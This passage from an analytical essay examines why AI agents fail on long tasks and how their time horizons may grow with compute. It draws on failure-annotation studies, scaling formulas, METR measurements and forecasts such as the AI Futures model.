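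In the study by Zhao and colleagues, how agents responded to error signals mattered more than whether they received them. Successful and failed runs received visible signals about equally often, but agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. In many of the failed attempts, the agent repeatedly fixed the wrong problem. The comparison is partly circular, however, because the annotators knew how each run had ended when they judged whether recovery was still possible.

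In 68 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the agent's error before the run failed, but the agent acted on it in only 7 of those. Claude also judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have prevented 35 of the failures. In another 56, it judged that the agent would probably have repeated the error, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. If Claude is right, most of these failures would recur in the same place, which would fit the hardest-subtask account, but nobody reran the agents to check.

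Mistakes also tend to follow other mistakes. In software repair, Rahman and colleagues found that 3.0% of steps were wrong when the step before was correct, and 40.4% when it was wrong. In terminal tasks the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, and so would an agent stuck on something it can't do.

Mistakes also tend to fall in the same runs, so compounding the average risk per step underestimates the share of runs without a mistake, at least for terminal tasks. If every terminal run had the average length of 31 steps and a 5.3% risk of a mistake at each step, about 18% of runs would contain no mistake. If run lengths followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the figure would be about 37%. The annotators found no mistake in 55% of terminal runs. That 55% includes failed runs in which they couldn't identify a decisive mistake, so the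 true gap is smaller. In software repair, there is hardly any gap.

### Slips, gaps in knowledge and bad plans

The cause of a mistake might show which account it supports, even when its position doesn't. Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors into three groups:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The agent misused information it had or could have checked | 57.9% | Assuming that a command had worked |
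| The agent lacked the knowledge or skill | 32.8% | Not knowing how a tool works |
| Something outside the agent's control, or other | 9.4% | A blocked connection |

The middle group fits the hardest-subtask account. The largest group looks more like careless slips, but slips need not be random. If a task contains a misleading message and the model always believes such messages, it will make the same mistake in every run. Avoiding that mistake is then the hard subtask, even though a person would find it easy. We would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to learn which of these errors recur.

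*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* sorts failures into seven categories instead. Four arise during the run: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly, and building on earlier errors. The paper attributes the other three to the agent's design: running out of memory, forgetting a constraint that is still in the context, and acting on false assumptions. The first four categories made up 72.5% of failures. A language model assigned the categories, and its choices agreed well with one person's on 40 runs.

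That split doesn't match the two accounts. The 72.5% includes both building on earlier errors, which fits the step-counting account, and bad planning, which fits the hardest-subtask account. A run can also belong to several categories at once. An agent told to buy only new products might forget the rule after many pages of browsing and put a refurbished one in the basket. That could be a random lapse or a sign that the agent can't remember a rule for that long.

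The mix of failures changes between models too. Kwa and colleagues at METR read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. GPT-4 gave up or submitted too early in 8 runs, compared with 16 for o1. Bad plans and faulty reasoning caused 10 of GPT-4's failures and 13 of o1's. These are small samples of old models, and a stronger model's failed runs come from harder tasks. The larger annotation studies also mostly use models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so their proportions may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

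Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, has few obvious hard subtasks. The agent makes a long series of simple decisions, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, every model tested had some runs that went off course after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got caught in a loop. Since the individual decisions are easy, these failures fit an explanation based on the number of steps better than one based on a lack of ability. But they don't fit the assumption that every step carries the same independent risk of error, because a loop is one error that keeps repeating.

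### Is the risk concentrated in a few decisive steps?

Studies of failed runs often trace a long run's failure to one step. This doesn't confirm Arbuzov and colleagues' claim that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. As with the hardest subtask, anyone can find such a step after the fact, even if all the steps were equally risky.

Supporting the claim requires identifying the risky steps before knowing which runs failed. The 9% figure that Arbuzov and colleagues cite meets this condition because it was measured without using failures, but it describes tokens that depend on distant context, not tokens that go wrong. The decisive steps in the restart experiment would have been hard to pick out in advance by type, because Shen and colleagues found that 81% of them were reads, compared with 75% of all steps.

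## How should time horizons grow under each account?

AI developers train each generation of models with more computing power, or compute, than the last, and most forecasts of time horizons assume that horizons grow because compute does. Such forecasts require an estimate of how much a given increase in compute lengthens the horizon. Under the step-counting account, this depends on how quickly errors become rarer, while under the hardest-subtask account it depends on how many very hard subtasks remain.

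### Growth when errors become rarer

Language models' error rates tend to fall as a power of the compute that goes into training them. Let $C$ be *effective* compute, which is raw compute multiplied by any gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. If the per-step error rate is $e = A\,C^{-\alpha}$ for constants $A$ and $\alpha$, the 50% horizon is

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{e} = \frac{0.69}{A}\,C^{\alpha}$$

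The horizon is therefore also a power of compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ every year, the horizon grows by a factor of $g^\alpha$, and its doubling time in years is

$$T_2 = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha \ln g}$$

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* attributes the exponential growth of horizons to repeated halving of the error rate. The same progress looks like a slowdown on tasks of fixed length that the agent already completes half the time, because each further halving adds less to its success rate than the one before.

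The speed of growth depends on $\alpha$. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* calculates that if errors fell in line with the loss under the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, halving them would take roughly 90 times as much compute, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.15.

Measured horizons rise faster than that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. Horizons rose roughly as compute to the power of 0.454, so they doubled with 4.6 times the compute. But most of these horizons are estimates from scores on other benchmarks. Only the Llama models attempted METR's tasks, under less careful conditions than usual.

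The gap may arise partly because the loss counts every token, including a choice between two synonyms, while few tokens can ruin a run. Recovery may also contribute. In the three-state model, the fatal error rate is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the share that the agent fails to repair. If mistakes fell as $C^{-0.15}$ and the unrepaired share as $C^{-0.30}$, fatal errors would fall as $C^{-0.45}$. The second exponent was chosen to close the gap, but the calculation shows that modest gains in avoiding and repairing mistakes can combine to produce fast growth in time horizons.

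Some errors may not become rarer with compute at all. Instructions can be ambiguous, and servers can drop a connection. If such causes add a constant risk $e_0$ to every step, the horizon becomes

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{e_0 + A\,C^{-\alpha}}$$

and can never exceed $0.69/e_0$. With a floor of one fatal error per 10,000 steps, the limit is about 6,900 steps. Suppose the other errors start at 1% per step. Growth looks almost exponential at first, and when those errors have fallen to the level of the floor, the horizon is about 3,500 steps. Only one more doubling is then possible, however much compute the developer adds. A long record of exponential growth is therefore compatible with a limit only a few doublings away. Voting on each step wouldn't remove this limit if every attempt ran into the same problem.

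### Growth when fewer subtasks are out of reach

Under the strict hardest-subtask account, the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-F(a))$ subtasks, where $1-F(a)$ is the share of subtasks beyond an agent of ability $a$. The horizon's growth depends on how quickly that share shrinks as ability rises. The next table assumes that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and that compute grows exponentially, so ability rises at a constant rate, set here to one unit a year. The four distributions of difficulty are illustrations, not estimates.

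| Ability | Exponential tail | Normal tail | Tail falling as $1/a^2$ | Difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 30 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 14 | 513 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 37 | 21,900 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 103 | 2.4 million | 17 | no limit |

With an exponential tail, the horizon soon grows by a factor of about 2.7 every year. This is the same growth that step-counting predicts. If ability is $a = k \ln C$, the share of subtasks out of reach is

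$$1 - F(a) = e^{-a} = C^{-k}$$

which is a power law in compute, just like the per-step error rate. So steady exponential growth can't favour either account.

If ability rises steadily and subtask difficulty has a normal tail, the time horizon grows superexponentially. Its doubling time falls from about four months between abilities 1 and 2 to about two months between abilities 3 and 4. Very hard subtasks are so rare in this pool that each equal gain in ability multiplies the horizon by a larger factor. With the $1/a^2$ tail, ability has to rise by 41% for each doubling, so each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. If difficulty has an upper limit, the horizon becomes unlimited once ability reaches that limit.

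These results depend as much on the assumption that ability grows linearly as on the tails. If ability doubled at regular intervals, the $1/a^2$ tail would produce exponential growth. An analysis by Ho and colleagues, cited in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, gives the linear assumption some support. It used item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one capability index, which rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. But the index's units come from assuming an S-shaped relation between ability and success, so it isn't an independent measurement of the scale on which subtasks become harder.

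The table also assumes that the agent never fails a subtask within its ability. Under the S-shaped curve for borderline subtasks, which has steepness $s$, an agent of ability $a$ fails even a subtask of difficulty zero with a probability of about $e^{-sa}$. If a fixed share of the subtasks in a pool have difficulty zero or higher, the average risk can't shrink faster than $e^{-sa}$ in the long run. The horizon can then grow superexponentially for a while, but it eventually grows no faster than exponentially.

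The same change makes the infinite horizon in the last column finite. Suppose every subtask has a difficulty of 5 and $s$ is 3. An agent of ability 7 still fails about one subtask in 400, so its 50% horizon is 280 subtasks. At ability 8, the horizon is about 5,600. Each further unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 20, but it remains finite at every ability level.

### If compute growth slows

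Whitfill and colleagues used a power law between compute and the horizon to estimate how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's trend. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and further improvements may get harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rates satisfy

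$$\text{horizon growth} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{compute growth}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the exponent of 0.454, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute. This $\beta$ isn't the slope of METR's curve. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. The whole multiplier would then be about 0.89, so horizons would grow almost as fast as compute. Halving compute growth would halve horizon growth, or reduce it by about 45% if the number of human researchers kept growing at its old rate.

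Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from around 2028. In that forecast, an AI with a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. This second delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts lower, so more of the required growth falls in the slow period. The forecast applies only if AI can't speed up research much without additional compute, which Whitfill and colleagues assume.

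The size of the delay also depends on the power law. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen models, whose training compute varied by a factor of about 10,000, a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation. Replacing each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss raised this to 95%. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, a normal tail should make the line bend upwards, but it levelled off slightly at the top. This is some evidence against a thin tail, but only among older, mostly small models with short horizons.

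If subtask difficulty did have a normal tail, a slowdown in compute would delay longer horizons less than it would under a power law. Suppose ability reaches 3 in the table above and then rises by only half a unit a year. The horizon, which doubled about four times in the preceding year, would double 2.5 times in the first slow year, 2.9 in the second, 3.2 in the third and 3.6 in the fourth. Under a power law, growth would stay at half its old rate throughout the slowdown.

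Oliver Sourbut reaches a similar forecast from the hardest-subtask account, but gives more weight to training data. He thinks the share of requirements that agents can't meet has shrunk because developers have trained them on exponentially growing amounts of relevant experience. In software and mathematics, developers can generate more of this experience by having models practise on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Sourbut estimates that such practice is growing perhaps tenfold a year. He expects growth to slow to about fourfold a year, possibly in 2026, once developers can no longer shift compute to such practice from other uses. Growth could later slow to about 1.5-fold a year, the pace at which hardware improves.

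Sourbut predicts slower exponential growth but doesn't give a doubling time. Under the power law, if horizons double every four months when practice grows tenfold a year, they would double every 6.6 months if practice grew only fourfold a year, and every 23 months if it grew 1.5-fold. Better algorithms could offset some of this slowdown. Sourbut says he is nervous about the prediction because people have so often been wrong in announcing that AI progress was about to stall.

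Sourbut also expects practice in software to transfer poorly to fields such as medical discovery or robotics. If agents instead became more careful in general, horizons should rise in many fields at once. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from very different levels. This could be because developers made agents more careful in general, or because they gathered more data in each field.

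Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", though more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. They also expected AI to start automating much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to reach one-month horizons. This effect is consistent with both accounts, because faster research could reduce errors or bring hard subtasks within reach.

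### Does each doubling get easier?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that horizons should grow superexponentially even without faster research. Its main reason is that long projects require few skills that shorter ones don't. People complete long projects by planning, keeping track of what they have done, learning new skills and dividing the work into smaller goals. An AI that mastered these abilities could apply them to projects of any length. According to the group's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, extending the horizon from one second to one day should require more new skills than extending it from one year to 100,000 years, although each multiplies the horizon by roughly 100,000.

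This amounts to the hardest-subtask account with a thin tail or an upper limit on difficulty. If ten-year projects contain few obstacles that don't appear in one-year projects, an agent that can do a one-year project can probably do a ten-year one. The argument is plausible for planning and organisation, but less clearly so for projects that need a new scientific idea, because longer projects may require harder ideas as well as more work.

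*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also argues from the definition of a horizon. If an AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues likewise wrote that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. They added that this wouldn't make it arbitrarily capable, only able to complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long.

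The AI Futures model expresses the idea in one parameter, which can be written $d$. Each doubling of the horizon takes $d$ times as much progress in effective compute as the doubling before. If effective compute grows steadily and the next doubling takes a time $T$, the time needed for *all* future doublings is

$$T + dT + d^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-d}$$

as long as $d$ is less than 1. With a first doubling of four months and a $d$ of 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With a $d$ of 1, growth is exponential and the horizon never becomes infinite. Above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

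These cases are hard to tell apart in early data. In the example with a $d$ of 0.9, the horizon doubles 3.4 times in the first year, compared with three times under exponential growth, so it ends the year 31% longer. METR's Thomas Kwa has said that error bars are typically about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for newer models. After two years, the superexponential horizon would be about 6.5 times as long as the exponential one, a gap that would be much easier to notice if METR could still measure it.

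Forecast dates depend heavily on this parameter. In the December 2025 version of the model, raising $d$ from 0.92 to 1 with the other settings at their defaults delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to resemble *AI 2027*, raising $d$ from 0.85 to 1 delayed it from December 2027 to November 2034. Kwa notes that changing $d$ can move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

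The group defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading AI company would find harder to give up than all its human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, reported in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that, under his own settings, assuming a purely exponential trend delayed the predicted date of this milestone by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that horizons double every four months, as they seemed to have done recently, the date moved up to 2030. The current doubling time can therefore matter almost as much as whether later doublings get easier.

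The main objection to an infinite horizon comes from the step-counting account. If every step carries some chance, however small, of a random error that the agent can't repair, the success rate falls toward zero as tasks get longer, so the horizon is finite even if no subtask is too hard. In the AI Futures argument, lack of ability is the only obstacle, so an agent with all the necessary abilities would have no limit on its horizon.

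Both obstacles can operate at once. The risk per subtask is then roughly the sum of the share out of reach and the chance of a random fatal error:

$$n_{50} \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-F(a)) + e}$$

Suppose difficulty has a normal tail and random errors ruin one subtask in 10,000. The horizon is about 30 subtasks at ability 2, 480 at ability 3, 5,300 at ability 4 and 6,900 at ability 5. Growth is superexponential at first, when hard subtasks cause most failures, and nearly stops once random errors cause most of them. If developers also keep reducing random errors, the horizon keeps growing at the rate those errors decline. A period of superexponential growth therefore wouldn't show that the horizon was approaching infinity.

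The objection doesn't settle the forecast, because an automated coder doesn't need an infinite horizon. A risk of one fatal error per billion steps would keep the horizon finite, but an agent could still complete half of all tasks that take almost 700 million steps. The forecast date depends on whether doublings speed up between the current horizon and the one an automated coder requires, which could happen even with a tiny random risk.

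The definitional argument has a different weakness, because it changes what the horizon measures. METR's horizon depends on the agent's own success rate, whether or not people would do better. An AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon in this sense if, for example, both failed at most projects lasting centuries but the AI failed less often.

Measurements relative to people can also rise sharply without any jump in ability. For example, the time a chess grandmaster needs to think per move to beat the best computer would rise as computers improved, and become infinite once no amount of thinking was enough. Yet a direct measure of the computers' playing strength would continue to rise smoothly. Likewise, an infinite time horizon relative to people might mean only that human time had stopped being a useful scale.

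Even before then, that scale is doubtful for very long tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long successful human attempts take, but people usually fail at the hardest long projects. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after other skilled mathematicians had failed for centuries. Calling the proof a seven-year task understates its difficulty, and an AI that completed half of such tasks might outperform almost everyone.

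The argument from definition also does not make an early date more likely. Its conclusion is only that growth must accelerate if AI is to reach an infinite horizon, and it includes no cause for that acceleration. The argument about skills is more useful because it does include one.

Forecasters also disagree about which horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo considered both one month and 100 years possible. These are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at a doubling time of four months, but far less time if each doubling became much quicker. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave most weight instead to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Its reasons included uncertainty about the required horizon and strong disagreement over superexponential growth.

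### The record since 2019

METR compared three curves for the growth in time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR hadn't seen growth slow down, so it had no basis for estimating a ceiling.

But growth has sped up. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but even if only the newest ones had fallen by that much, the 89-day doubling time would have risen by just a few days. Other estimates show slower growth. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the recent doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

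If the tail is thin, the doubling time should be shorter, and AI Futures Project originally suggested superexponential growth as a possible reason for the faster pace of 2024 and 2025. Kokotajlo later leaned against that explanation. He pointed out that progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, although nobody expects scores on those to grow superexponentially. From 2024, companies were also greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. They can't keep expanding it that fast once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected time horizon growth to return towards its long-run average.

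By early 2026, the forecasts had shifted back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This change in opinion doesn't measure the doubling time or show that the faster pace came from easier doublings.

Reinforcement learning could speed up growth in time horizons under either account. Practice on long tasks could make a model less careless or teach it to notice and repair mistakes, which would lower its rate of fatal errors. It could also teach the model to do subtasks it couldn't do before. Kwa and colleagues thought this training might have provided a one-time boost, after which growth would slow.

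Comparing the horizon with a separate measure of ability can show whether the tail is thin. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the best score had risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Epoch's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

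If each point of ability had added more doublings than the last, the horizon's growth should have sped up more than the index's. The two sped up by similar amounts. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the full period and every 89 days since 2024, which is 2.2 times as fast, or about 1.5 times as fast if the later estimate of 4.2 months per doubling is right. The index's growth became 1.9 times as fast. The periods don't match exactly, and the 196-day average includes the recent fast years, so the comparison can't rule out a moderately thin tail. But the simplest reading is that models improved faster, while each point of ability added about as many doublings as before.

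The index rose from 125.8 points for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. In METR's January 2026 figures, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 214 between the same two models. That is 5.9 doublings, or about one for every four points. An exponential tail would keep this rate constant. So would step-counting, if each extra point on the index lowered the fatal error rate by the same percentage.

METR reports that the horizons at 50% and 80% success have also grown at similar rates. Either account can produce a constant hazard rate, which fixes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. Differences between tasks lower this ratio, but the horizons still grow together if the success curve keeps the same shape. Parallel growth is therefore also consistent with both accounts.

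METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The trend may not hold at very high success rates if some failures are unrelated to task length. If faulty tools caused 2% of runs to fail on even the shortest tasks, the agent would have no 99% horizon, however much it improved on long tasks.

On one kind of task, 50% time horizons may already be growing faster than 90% horizons. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have 50% horizons of years to decades, but 90% horizons of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. If the hazard rate were constant, the 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of two years would mean a 90% horizon of more than three months. The forecast therefore implies large differences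 between tasks, even in a group that excludes much of what agents find hard.

It also shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks are chosen. Leaving out tasks that need new ideas removes some of the hardest subtasks, and easy checks let an agent find and fix its mistakes. Both changes should lengthen the horizon, so a very high value on these tasks wouldn't show which obstacle had mattered more. It also couldn't be treated as a continuation of METR's trend, because METR's suite contains a different mix of tasks.

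Even within METR's suite, we can't tell from horizon growth alone which failures have become rarer. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A later model's horizon could rise by the same amount whether it became more reliable on the mixed tasks or completed some that GPT-5 always failed.

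METR's task suite is now too easy to measure the strongest models accurately. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Decoder, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. That lower bound can't show whether growth has stayed exponential, slowed or sped up.

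Longer tasks would extend the record, but the longer a task is, the more it costs METR to build it and to pay skilled people to attempt it. In late 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would largely have given up measuring horizons by 2027. It might then be impossible to tell steady exponential growth from growth toward an infinite horizon.
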